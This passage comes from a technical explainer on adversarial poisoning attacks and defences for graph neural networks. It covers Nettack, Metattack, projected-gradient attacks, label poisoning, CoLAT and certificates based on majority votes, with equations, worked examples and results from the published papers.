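These scores are exact for the surrogate. Attacks on neural networks usually rely instead on a gradient, which measures how fast the margin changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. This works well for images, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, but an edge is either present or absent. In the example, the gradient for the link between T and Q is about −1.17. Extending that slope to a full edge gives an estimated margin of 0.64 − 1.17 = −0.53, which would be a misclassification, but the true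 margin is 0.14 and the node is still classified correctly. The slope flattens as the edge is added, because each increment also raises the degrees by which the weights are divided. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against actual changes for several entries of the adjacency matrix and found that some differed even in sign.

Nettack chooses changes *greedily*. It makes the single change that most reduces the margin, updates the graph, rescores the remaining candidates, and repeats until the budget is used up. In the example, if the first change links T to Q, the second links T to R, and the margin falls to −0.11, so T is misclassified. With five changes on Cora-ML, the loop scores about 14,000 candidate edges instead of 1.5 quadrillion sets of five.

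Choosing changes greedily can miss harmful combinations. Deleting the link between T and S looks like the worst move in the table, because T would then depend only on its own words and its margin would rise to 1.00. But once T is linked to Q, the same deletion lowers the margin from 0.14 to −0.04. The greedy choice was still better here, but in a larger graph some pairs of changes may do great harm even though neither does much alone. *EvA* (2025) raises this problem for attacks that rank edges by gradient and proposes an evolutionary search over whole sets of edges instead.

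Nettack can also change words. The surrogate's scores are linear in $X$, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing a word as long as the strongest wrong topic stays the same. At each step, Nettack compares the best edge change with the best word change and makes the stronger one. In tests on the surrogate, changing edges had more effect than changing words, and a mixture of both caused a misclassification after about three changes.

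### Changes that should escape notice

A person can look at an altered image and judge whether anything seems wrong, but can't do this for a graph with thousands of nodes, so Zügner and colleagues used two statistical rules instead.

The rule for edges protects the degree distribution, that is, how many papers have one link, how many have two, and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Nettack fits one power law to the degrees of the clean and the changed graph together, and then a separate one to each graph. It compares the two fits by their log-likelihoods $\ell$, which are higher the better a curve fits the degrees:

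$$\Lambda=2\,\big(\ell_{\text{separate}}-\ell_{\text{together}}\big)$$

A large $\Lambda$ means that the two graphs probably have different degree distributions. Statisticians would normally draw this conclusion when $\Lambda$ exceeds 3.84, a threshold that gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases. Nettack only makes changes that keep $\Lambda$ below 0.004. A defender with a threshold that low would raise a false alarm for 95 per cent of untouched pairs of graphs, so changes that pass are very hard to detect with this test. But the rule depends only on how many links each paper has, not on which papers they join, so a link between two papers with nothing in common can pass as easily as any other.

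The rule for words looks at which words have occurred together. Let $S_u$ be the set of words in paper $u$, let $E_{ij}=1$ if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared in the same paper, and let $d_j$ be the number of different words with which $j$ has appeared. Nettack may add word $i$ to the paper only if

$$\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}>\sigma$$

The left side is the probability of reaching $i$ by picking a random word in the paper, then a random word that has appeared with it. The threshold $\sigma$ is half the largest value the left side could take. For example, suppose a paper contains only "neuron", which has appeared with 10 other words, and "method", which has appeared with 1,000, so the threshold is about 0.025. A word that has appeared only with "method" gets 0.0005 and fails, while one that has appeared with "neuron" gets at least 0.05 and passes. Deleting a word is always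 allowed, since it creates no new combination.

With the rule, the words that Nettack changed most often in papers on neural networks included "probabilistic" and "bayesian". Without it, they included "efforts" and "david", although no paper in that class had contained "david". Both rules made the attack less conspicuous, and it still succeeded.

### Direct attacks, influencer attacks and the budget

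An attacker may control only some of the nodes. Zügner and colleagues call these attacker nodes and require every changed edge to have at least one of them as an endpoint. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. Their experiments with influencer attacks instead used five randomly chosen neighbours of the target.

The link between S and Q in the table is an influencer attack on T. It does not change T's own links, and it lowers the margin from 0.64 to 0.45, much less than a direct link does.

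The attacker's budget was $\Delta=d_v+2$ changes, where $d_v$ is the target's number of links. Zügner and colleagues tied the budget to the number of links because well-connected nodes had proved harder to attack. An average paper in Cora-ML has between five and six links, so the attacker can make seven or eight changes. Later work has criticised the budget for allowing more changes than the target has links.

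### Nettack's results in 2018

In each of their five random splits, Zügner and colleagues trained the surrogate and chose 40 test nodes that it classified correctly: the 10 with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 at random. They attacked each target separately and trained a GCN ten times on each attacked graph. Ngo and colleagues report that most later work copied this choice of targets and criticise it for including too few nodes with many links.

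The table gives the share of targets that the retrained GCN classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The shares are below 1 even without an attack because the targets were selected using the surrogate, and a GCN sometimes classifies them differently, most likely the 10 with the lowest margins.

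On Cora-ML, a direct attack by Nettack cut the share of targets classified correctly from 0.90 to 0.01. Nettack chose its edits using a simpler surrogate model with frozen weights, but they also worked against a GCN trained on the edited graph. A random attack, which links the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes, lowered the share to 0.61. A substantial part of the damage therefore requires only enough links to papers of other classes, and the further fall to 0.01 is due to Nettack's choice of edits.

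Exact scoring's advantage over the gradient attack depends on the dataset. On Cora-ML, exact scoring gained only two percentage points over the gradient attack. On PolBlogs it gained 35, and the gradient attack did worse than random links. The evidence for exact scoring comes mostly from PolBlogs, the only one of the three graphs that is not a citation network.

Influencer attacks, which don't modify the target itself, reduced the share of targets classified correctly on Cora-ML to 0.67, a much weaker effect than that of a direct attack. They hardly worked on PolBlogs. Blogs have 27 links on average, so five neighbours probably contribute too little to the prediction.

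Zügner and colleagues also tested the edits on Column Network, a different GNN, and DeepWalk, which learns a representation of each node from random walks along the links, without using words or labels. After direct attacks on Cora-ML, Column Network classified 17 per cent of targets correctly and DeepWalk 2 per cent. On PolBlogs, Column Network still classified 47 per cent correctly. Edits that harm a GCN do not harm every model to the same degree, which is unsurprising because the surrogate is almost a GCN.

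Targets with many links were only slightly harder to attack. After the attack, the GCN correctly classified 0.3 per cent of targets with one to five links and 5 per cent of those with more than 100. The attack could make more changes for targets with more links, so each target in the second group faced over a hundred changes.

Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack when it had only the part of Cora-ML nearest to the target. Direct attacks still did considerable damage when this part was 10 per cent of the graph, but influencer attacks needed about 75 per cent.

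It is unclear which of the two graphs called Cora-ML produced these results. The paper gives the size of the larger graph, but the conference slides report the same results for the smaller one, which has 2,485 nodes.

### Metattack: a gradient through training

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across the whole graph could run Nettack on one target after another. Zügner and Günnemann tried this, choosing a new random target for each change. With a budget of 5 per cent of the edges, the attack finished within three days only on Citeseer, the sparsest of their three graphs, where it raised a GCN's error from 28.5 to 31.9 per cent.

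Metattack handles the two-level problem by calculating how changing each edge would affect the trained weights, whereas Nettack keeps the weights fixed during its search. Zügner and Günnemann borrowed the technique from research on tuning hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that stay constant while training adjusts the weights. If every step of training is differentiable, one can compute how a small change to a hyperparameter would affect the trained model. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and tunes it to make the model worse.

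For example, a model could have one weight $w$ and the training loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, where $a$ is a number in the training data. If training starts at $w=0$ with a learning rate of 0.5, then $w=0.5a$ after one step and $w=0.75a$ after two. An attacker who raises $a$ by 0.1 therefore raises the weight after two steps by 0.075. An attacker who treated the trained weight as fixed would miss this effect, which is the only way $a$ can change the model's predictions.

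A GCN has thousands of weights, but the calculation has the same form. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$ the loss on the unlabelled papers, which the attacker wants to increase. After $T$ steps,

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

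The first term is the effect of the edges on predictions when the weights stay fixed. The second is their effect through training, and Metattack builds it up step by step:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta_t;A)$$

Zügner and Günnemann call the total a *meta-gradient*. In their experiments they computed it through 100 steps of training.

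The attacker doesn't know the true labels of the unlabelled papers, so the main version of Metattack uses the surrogate's predictions on the clean graph as pseudo-labels. This is possible only because the task is transductive, which lets the attacker estimate the damage on the very papers the model will be tested on.

The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate, again the GCN without its ReLU, from random starting weights on the current graph.
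2. Compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Reverse the sign for pairs that already have a link, because an existing edge can only go from 1 to 0.
4. Add or delete the edge with the highest resulting score, provided that the change respects Nettack's rule on degrees and leaves no node without links, and go back to the first step.

The attacker can compute a gradient by letting edges take fractional values, but each change must add or remove a whole edge. A small step along the gradient would give nearly every pair of papers an edge with a tiny fractional weight.

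Metattack scores an edge using the slope for a tiny piece of it, which may be a poor guide to the effect of the full edge, as it was for T and Q. Nettack avoids this error by scoring edges exactly, but Metattack has no short formula for doing so because an edge affects the prediction through 100 steps of training. Recomputing everything after each change keeps the errors from accumulating.

The attack takes a lot of computation. A budget of 5 per cent of the edges of Cora-ML allows 399 changes, which require about 40,000 training steps. The attacker has to compute gradients through all of these steps and store the weights from each one. Zügner and Günnemann offer versions that need less computation. These compute an ordinary gradient at each training step, treating the weights as fixed, and add up the results. One of them raised the error on Pubmed from 13.8 to 16.4 per cent, compared with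 15.3 per cent for a simple random attack.

### Metattack's results in 2019

Zügner and Günnemann gave the model labels for 10 per cent of the nodes and measured its error on the other 90 per cent. They ran each attack on five splits and trained each model ten times on every attacked graph. With 5 per cent of the edges changed, the GCN had these error rates, in per cent:

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
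|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| Random, with all true labels | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Gradient that ignores training | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Metattack | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

The random attack, DICE, deletes links within classes and adds links between them. It uses the true labels of all nodes, which no real attacker would have, and still does much less harm than Metattack. So knowing which classes to connect isn't enough to match Metattack.

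The attack in the third row also ranks edges by a gradient computed after training, but it leaves out how the edges affect the weights. It raised the error on Cora-ML by only 0.6 percentage points, while Metattack raised it by 7.9. Nearly all of Metattack's advantage therefore comes from following the gradient back through training.

The damage depends heavily on the attack's budget. On Cora-ML, changing 1 per cent of the edges left the GCN's error almost unchanged, at 17.0 per cent. Changing 10 per cent raised the error to 34.5 per cent, and at 25 per cent the GCN classified fewer than half of the papers correctly.

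On Citeseer, after the attack had changed 5 per cent of the edges, both the GCN and Column Network did worse than logistic regression, a simple classifier that uses the words of each paper and ignores the links. Both had done better than logistic regression on the clean graph, but after the attack it was better to ignore the links than to use them.

But this result is easy to get on Citeseer, because the GCN started less than four percentage points ahead of logistic regression. The GCN reached 71.5 per cent accuracy on the clean graph, and logistic regression must have scored above the 67.8 per cent that Column Network still reached after the attack. Kipf and Welling had found a far larger lead on Cora with fewer labels.

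Metattack also worked when the attacker saw only part of the graph. Zügner and Günnemann ran it on a subgraph with 30 per cent of the nodes and copied the edits into the full graph. With a budget of 10 per cent, this raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6 per cent on the clean graph to 21.2 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent when the attacker had the whole graph.

### Swapping the weights

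A poisoned graph can do harm in two ways. The model may learn bad weights from it, or good weights may give bad predictions because each paper has the wrong neighbours. The two effects normally occur together, so to separate them, Zügner and Günnemann trained one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version in which Metattack had changed 25 per cent of the edges. They then tested both sets of weights on both graphs.

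| | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions on the clean graph | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Predictions on the poisoned graph | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Poisoning does almost all of its damage during training. A model trained on the clean graph lost only two percentage points of accuracy when it made predictions on the poisoned graph. A model trained on the poisoned graph classified only 52 per cent of papers correctly, even when it made predictions on the clean graph. Zügner and Günnemann also note this failure on clean data on their conference poster.

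This explains why the attack using the gradient that ignores training had so little effect. It also shows how much Metattack depends on the transductive setting. The same edits would have had little effect if the owner of the network had trained the model on a clean copy of it from before the attack, but the standard task has no such copy.

The experiment covers one graph and one attack, so it doesn't show that a GCN with good weights is safe from changed edges. Metattack chooses edits for their effect on a model that will be retrained. An attacker who knows the weights will stay fixed can choose different edits.

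### The projected-gradient attack

The attack by Xu and colleagues assumes that nobody will retrain the GCN and that the attacker knows its trained weights. Nettack and Metattack assume that the attacker knows less, since they never use the weights of the attacked model.

The attack gives every pair of nodes a number $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which says how far to change the pair, and computes the altered graph as

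$$A'_{ij}=A_{ij}+(1-2A_{ij})\,s_{ij}$$

If $s_{ij}=0$, the pair of nodes stays as it is, and if $s_{ij}=1$, a missing edge is added or an existing one removed. Values in between produce a fraction of an edge, which has no meaning in a citation network but lets the attacker use ordinary gradient descent. For Cora, this means about 3.7 million values, one for each pair of nodes, all of which can change at every step. Nettack and Metattack change one edge at a time and never reverse a change, while here the value for a change that looked useful early on can fall back toward zero as others rise.

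After a gradient step, the numbers may add up to more than the budget $\epsilon$. The attack then *projects* them, which means it moves to the nearest set of numbers between 0 and 1 whose total is at most $\epsilon$. To do this, it subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from every number, then replaces negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1, with $\mu$ chosen so that the total is $\epsilon$. For example, if the numbers are 1.2, 0.7 and 0.2 after a gradient step and the budget is one edge, subtracting $\mu = 0.45$ gives 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25. The last becomes 0, which brings the total to 1.

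After 200 such steps, the attacker still has a fraction for each pair, but a pair must be either changed or left alone. Xu and colleagues treat each fraction as the probability of changing that pair. In the example, a random draw would change the first pair with probability 0.75 and the second with 0.25. They make 20 draws, discard those that exceed the budget, and keep the one that causes the most errors.

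They tried two measures of harm for the gradient to follow. One is the usual training loss with its sign reversed. The other is the classification margin with a floor,

$$\max\{M_i,\,-\kappa\}$$

where $\kappa\geq 0$ sets how wrong a prediction needs to be. As soon as the margin of paper $i$ drops to $-\kappa$, pushing it further brings no benefit, so the attack can spend its budget on papers that the model still classifies correctly. In practice the two measures performed about equally well.

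The experiments used the same numbers of training labels and test papers as the original GCN task, but five different splits. Like Metattack, the attack used predicted labels for the test papers. On Cora, changing 5 per cent of the edges raised the fixed GCN's error from 18.2 to 28.0 per cent. Under the same conditions, Metattack raised it to 22.7 per cent and a greedy attack without retraining raised it to 25.2 per cent. On Citeseer, the error rose from 28.9 to 36.0 per cent with the reversed training loss and to 37.1 per cent with the margin.

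A GCN with clean weights lost almost ten percentage points of accuracy when the attacker changed 5 per cent of the edges and chose the changes to target those weights. Even Metattack's edits lowered its accuracy by 4.5 points here, more than the two points that Zügner and Günnemann measured in the weight-swap experiment with five times as many changes, so the size of the effect varies with the graph and the labels.

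For models that do retrain, Xu and colleagues added a *min-max* version, which *GJDNet* uses. It alternates between some updates to the weights, which repair the damage, and one update to the fractions, which increases it again. This imitates retraining without computing a gradient through all of it. Against the GCN with the weights this procedure produced, the min-max attack reached an error of 30.8 per cent on Cora, compared with 29.6 for Metattack. On Citeseer, Metattack reached 39.7 per cent and the better min-max variant 39.6. Xu and colleagues warn that this comparison is not quite fair, since the alternating procedure may not train the weights fully, and some of the errors could come from poor training instead of the attack.

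## What having few labels does to attacks and defences

On the standard split of Cora, the topics of 140 papers determine what a GCN predicts for the other 2,568. An attacker who can make only a few changes does best to make them around those 140 papers, and anyone trying to prove that a model is safe has very little data to work with. In practice, the attacker is hardly hindered by not having the other 2,568 topics.

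### Guessing the hidden labels

Metattack tries to increase a loss that is computed from labels, and Zügner and Günnemann compared three sources for those labels. The first is the training labels, used in the hope that a model that fits its own training papers badly will do badly everywhere. The second is the surrogate's predictions for the unlabelled papers, which are the pseudo-labels of the main version. The third is the true labels of the unlabelled papers, which no real attacker would have and which serve only as a reference point. The table gives the GCN's error in per cent after each version had changed 5 per cent of the edges.

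| Labels in the attacker's loss | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| Training labels | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Pseudo-labels | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| True labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

On Cora-ML, attacks on a GCN did more harm when they used guessed labels than when they used true ones. The gap of 3.5 points is well outside the confidence intervals, which are a point or less either way. But true labels did more harm on PolBlogs, and also on Cora-ML when the attacked model was Column Network (21.6 per cent error, against 20.3 with guessed labels).

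The shape of the loss may explain part of this. If a model gives a paper's true topic the probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to that topic's score has size $1-p$. That size is 0.95 for a paper the model gets wrong with $p=0.05$, but only 0.1 for one it gets right with $p=0.9$. With true labels, the papers that are already wrong therefore dominate the gradient, and the attack uses up changes on them without adding errors. With pseudo-labels, every paper counts as correct at the start. PolBlogs fits this account, since few blogs are wrong before the attack. Citeseer fits it less well, because more than a quarter of its papers start out wrong but the two versions perform almost equally well.

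Keeping the test labels secret gives almost no protection. A GCN classifies five in six papers in Cora-ML correctly, so most of its guesses at those labels are right.

Withholding every label helps more. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhan and Pei, 2021) describes an attack for someone who has the graph and the words but no labels, and who does not know which papers the model will train on. A clustering algorithm sorts the papers into groups, and the group numbers serve as labels. The attack then divides the papers into five parts, trains a surrogate model on each, and adds up the five scores for every possible change. It discards the half of the paper pairs on which the five scores disagree most.

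On Cora-ML, this attack raised a GCN's error to 30.3 per cent by changing 20 per cent of the edges, compared with 24.8 per cent for edges added at random. On Cora the figures were 23.9 and 21.3 per cent. Metattack, which used the training labels and had the same budget, left 44.1 per cent of Cora's test papers misclassified. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of labels, because Zhan and Pei also barred their own attack from linking papers with almost no words in common. But an attack without labels is clearly weaker, and much of the difference comes from not knowing which papers the model learns from.

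### Damage near the labelled papers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, counted how many of the edges changed by an attack involve training nodes. They ran Metattack on Cora with 10 per cent of the nodes for training and a budget of 5 per cent of the edges. Of its 253 changes, 13 were between two training nodes, 238 were between a training node and another node, and only 2 were between two nodes outside the training set. Random changes would involve a training node about one time in five. The projected-gradient attack showed the same pattern, and 242 of its 245 changes involved a training node.

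A budget of 5 per cent comes to about one changed link for each of the 248 training papers, which have four links on average. A budget of 20 per cent comes to more than four, so a typical training paper undergoes as many changes as it had links. A budget that looks modest for the whole graph is therefore very large for the papers that supply the labels.

The pattern depends on the split. Li and colleagues repeated the attacks with training sets of 10 to 90 per cent of the nodes and a fixed budget of 10 per cent of the edges. To measure concentration, they divided each region's share of the changes by its share of the original edges, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal. The last three columns give this measure for Metattack, and the columns before them give accuracy in per cent.

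| Training nodes | No attack | Metattack | Projected gradient | Two training nodes | Training and other | Two other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6 | 71.6 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 4.9 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 87.2 | 83.1 | 86.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 93.7 | 79.4 | 93.5 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.9 |

Doubling the training set from 10 to 20 per cent of the nodes cut Metattack's damage from 11.9 points to 5.3. At 50 per cent, the changes were spread almost evenly and the damage was 4.2 points. The damage was greatest at 90 per cent, because the attack switched to the few remaining test papers, with about 500 changes for only about 250 papers. The projected-gradient attack, by contrast, kept changing edges around the training papers and was almost harmless by 50 per cent.

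The usual 10 per cent split is thus one of the settings in which poisoning looks most dangerous. For example, Metattack lowers a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 12 points when a tenth of the papers have labels.

Li and colleagues explain the effect as a growing difference between the neighbourhoods a model learns from and those it has to classify. They proved a version of this for a simple random graph with two classes, in which every node has the same number of links. In this graph, a fixed number of cross-class edges within the training set creates a larger difference when the training set is smaller.

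Adding a fixed number of edges between training papers affects each one more when there are fewer of them. Suppose every paper has four links, of which 80 per cent on average lead to its own class, and a model averages over each paper and its neighbours. Other classes then contribute 0.8 of 5 nodes, or 16 per cent. An attacker adds 5 per cent more edges, all between training papers of different classes. If a tenth of the papers are in the training set, each training paper gets two new links, and other classes contribute 2.8 of 7 nodes, or 40 per cent. If half the papers are in the training set, each gets 0.4 new links on average, and the share rises only to 22 per cent. For papers outside the training set, it stays at 16 per cent in both cases.

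An experiment with one-way edges supports this account. An added edge normally passes features both ways, so it could do harm at either end. Li and colleagues took the edges Metattack added between training and test papers and let only one end receive the other's features. The attack did more damage than usual when only the training papers received features, and was much weaker when only the test papers did. This agrees with the weight-swapping experiment on Metattack, in which nearly all the harm came through the trained weights.

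However, concentrating changes around the training set doesn't by itself make an attack strong. Zhan and Pei restricted DICE, the random attack that uses true labels, to changes in or next to the training set. This made little difference at small budgets, but with half the edges changed, the error was 56 per cent higher than when the same attack was spread over the whole graph. Li and colleagues tried a similar restriction with budgets of up to 20 per cent and found a clearer benefit.

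Concentrated damage is also easier to avoid. In the 10/10/80 split, the validation set has as many labels as the training set, and Metattack hardly alters it. Zhan and Pei swapped the two sets and trained the GCN on the validation labels. On Cora, with 10 per cent of the edges changed, accuracy rose from 71.6 to 81.2 per cent. With 20 per cent changed, it rose from 55.9 to 80.5 per cent, within a few points of a GCN's accuracy on the clean graph.

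The swap works because the attacker planned for one set of labels and the defender used another. An attacker who expects the swap can aim at both sets, and most studies assume that the attacker has the same data as the defender. But the attacker would then have to spread the same budget over twice as many papers, and a defender who trained on both sets would be in the situation shown in the second row of the table instead of the first.

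Defences that clean the graph can use the same fact. Jaccard and GNNGuard both prune links between dissimilar papers. When Li and colleagues limited the pruning to links of training papers, accuracy on Cora under a 10 per cent attack rose from 74.7 to 77.5 per cent for Jaccard and from 74.9 to 78.5 for GNNGuard. They also proposed a defence that trains on pseudo-labels for the test papers, so that the set of papers with labels is no longer small. (If the pseudo-labels come from a graph that is still clean, they also carry information about the clean test graph into the model, which is a separate problem.)

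### Attacking the labels themselves

An attacker can also leave the graph alone and change the training labels. Liu, Huang and Yi, in *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation*, call this label poisoning. It is again a two-level problem, with the labels $\tilde{Y}$ in place of the edges as the thing to choose:

$$\max_{\tilde{Y}}\;\text{error}(\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta;A,X,\tilde{Y})\quad\text{and}\quad\big|\{l:\tilde{Y}_l\neq Y_l\}\big|\le k$$

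The error is the one on the unlabelled nodes, and the budget $k$ is the number of labels the attacker may flip.

In the five-paper graph, the damage from flipping one label depends on which label the attacker flips. With Q labelled as neural networks and T as learning theory, label propagation classifies P, R and S correctly. If the attacker flips Q, both labels are learning theory, so every paper gets that topic and P and R are wrong. If the attacker flips T instead, every paper gets neural networks and only S is wrong.

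This problem is easier than the one with edges, because labels enter some models in a very simple way. Take a GCN without its ReLU, write $M=\hat{A}^2X$ for its mixed features, and train it with squared error and a small penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Its scores for the unlabelled nodes $U$ then have an exact formula:

$$M_U\,\big(M_L^{\top}M_L+\lambda I\big)^{-1}M_L^{\top}\,\tilde{Y}$$

$M_L$ and $M_U$ are the rows of $M$ for labelled and unlabelled nodes. Everything to the left of $\tilde{Y}$ depends only on the graph and the words, so the attacker can compute it once and then find how much each label flip would change each prediction without retraining. LafAK, an attack from 2020, uses a closed-form solution of this kind, and later attacks use related linear or kernel models as surrogates.

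For some years, faulty tests made it hard to tell how well label poisoning attacks worked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2023) identified five common faults and found that in some settings the leading attacks did no better than flipping labels at random. Correcting the faults changed results on Cora-ML by up to 19.37 per cent. A longer study by the same researchers, *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (2024), introduced two families of attack that are up to 8 per cent stronger than the previous best.

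One of the faults is that earlier tests let the attacker corrupt the training labels but left the validation labels clean, although the same people or programs would usually produce both. The original Cora split has 500 validation labels and only 140 training labels. A defender with 500 labels known to be correct would have no reason to train on the 140 doubtful ones. Even if the defender uses the clean labels only to choose settings and decide when to stop training, this can favour a model that has not yet fitted the false labels. This fault makes attacks look weaker than they are. On their conference poster, Lingam and colleagues describe the existing attacks as ineffective once all the faults are fixed, so the other faults must have made attacks look stronger.

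Researchers disagree about how realistic label poisoning is, and the answer depends on who assigns the labels. Lingam and colleagues point out that labels often come from automated processes or crowds of anonymous workers, so malicious users may be able to corrupt them. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, object that the data owner's own experts often assign the labels, as with Twitter's labels for fake accounts, which are kept in a well-protected internal system. Having few labels can also help the defender, who can feasibly check 140 labels a second time unless each one took an expert months.

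### Training on deliberately wrong labels

One defence accepts that some labels are false and changes more of them on purpose. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, call it CoLAT. It uses two GCNs, a classifier and a detector, and repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
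2. Update the detector, which gives each node $i$ a vector $z_i$ of length one. For linked nodes with the same label, its loss is $1-z_i^{\top}z_j$, which is lowest when the two vectors coincide. For linked nodes with different labels, it is $\max(0,\,z_i^{\top}z_j-\gamma)$, which penalises vectors that are more similar than a threshold $\gamma$.
3. Average this loss over each labelled node's links. A high average means that the node's label fits badly with its surroundings.
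4. Take the labelled nodes with the highest averages, between 3 and 10 per cent of them, and give each the new label that the classifier currently considers least likely.

The detector relies on homophily, which is hard to measure when few nodes are labelled. Its loss compares the labels at both ends of a link, but only 140 of the 2,810 papers in Cora-ML are labelled. If these were spread at random, only about one link in 400 would join two labelled papers. The published description doesn't specify what label an unlabelled neighbour gets.

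Bissessur and colleagues used the splits of Lingam and colleagues, which have 140 training and 140 validation labels on Cora-ML. They tested two attacks from the same source: NTK, designed for two classes, and SMulti, which handles more. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of an undefended GCN, CoLAT and PIGNN, an earlier method for labels with random errors.

| Attack on Cora-ML | GCN | PIGNN | CoLAT |
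|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| NTK, 10% of labels | 64.7 | 67.3 | 77.7 |
| NTK, 30% | 46.3 | 45.8 | 53.4 |
| SMulti, 10% | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| SMulti, 30% | 35.6 | 48.9 | 67.4 |

Flipping a tenth of the labels lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy by 16 to 18 points, and CoLAT recovered more than two thirds of that loss. PIGNN did better than CoLAT on Citeseer with SMulti at 20 per cent, scoring 69.8 per cent against 62.0. On Pubmed, which has only 60 training labels, CoLAT scored 76.4 per cent under NTK at 30 per cent but 74.5 at 20 per cent. A stronger attack should not raise accuracy, so gaps of a few points in these results mean little. However, the undefended GCN scored 35.2 per cent under NTK at 30 per cent, and CoLAT's 41-point gain over it is too large to be noise.

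The reason the method works is less clear. Bissessur and colleagues attribute its success partly to repairing false labels. In one run they describe, SMulti had made 28 labels wrong, a tenth of the training and validation labels together. CoLAT restored 10 of them, gave another 7 a different wrong topic, and made 13 correct labels wrong. That left 31 wrong labels, up from 28, yet accuracy rose by 12 points. In a run with NTK, CoLAT restored no labels and accuracy still rose by 10 points.

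The benefit must therefore come largely from changing the labels repeatedly. A plausible explanation is that a classifier can't learn a false label if the suspicious labels keep changing. Another experiment also suggests that repetition matters. When Bissessur and colleagues used the detector to correct the labels only once, before training, accuracy under SMulti at 20 per cent rose by about 8 points, compared with about 26 for the full method.

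On Actor, a heterophilous network, CoLAT gained 4 points against SMulti at a rate of 10 per cent but nothing against NTK at rates up to 20 per cent. Bissessur and colleagues also report no results for an adaptive attack. They acknowledge that an attacker who targets the detector might do better, but consider such an attack hard to build. The attacker could, for example, prefer to flip the labels of papers whose neighbours already have mixed topics, where a false label stands out less.

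### Proof by majority vote

A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. The best-known certificates against poisoning come from image classification. To obtain them, the defender splits the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. An attacker who changes one training example affects only one part, and so at most one vote.

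Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class and $n_{c'}$ the number for the runner-up. Each change can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe against

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-n_{c'}}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, or sometimes one fewer, depending on how the vote breaks ties. If 51 of 80 models vote for neural networks and 20 for learning theory, then $r=15$, because 15 changes still leave the winner ahead by 36 votes to 35. Two conditions must hold. Training must be deterministic, so that unchanged data always give an unchanged vote. And the attacker must not be able to influence which part an example joins, so for labels the assignment depends only on the words of the paper, which this attacker can't alter.

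Since $r$ is at most $k/2$, a strong certificate requires splitting the training data into many parts. CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 training images, so each model still has 50 when the data is split into 1,000 parts. The vote is then provably correct for half the test images even if an attacker flips 392 labels.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that the same method performs poorly on citation networks. Even when 40 per cent of the nodes in Cora-ML are labelled, using 281 parts leaves about four labels in each, too few to cover all seven topics. With 80 parts, the GCNs' vote classifies only about 40 per cent of papers correctly before any attack, compared with 78.77 per cent for a single GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 parts, accuracy falls to just over 20 per cent.

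Most of their experiments use labels for 30 per cent of the nodes, or 843 on Cora-ML, six times the 140 in the original Cora split. Dividing 140 labels into 20 parts would leave seven in each, at best one per topic, and even a unanimous vote would be safe against only 10 flips.

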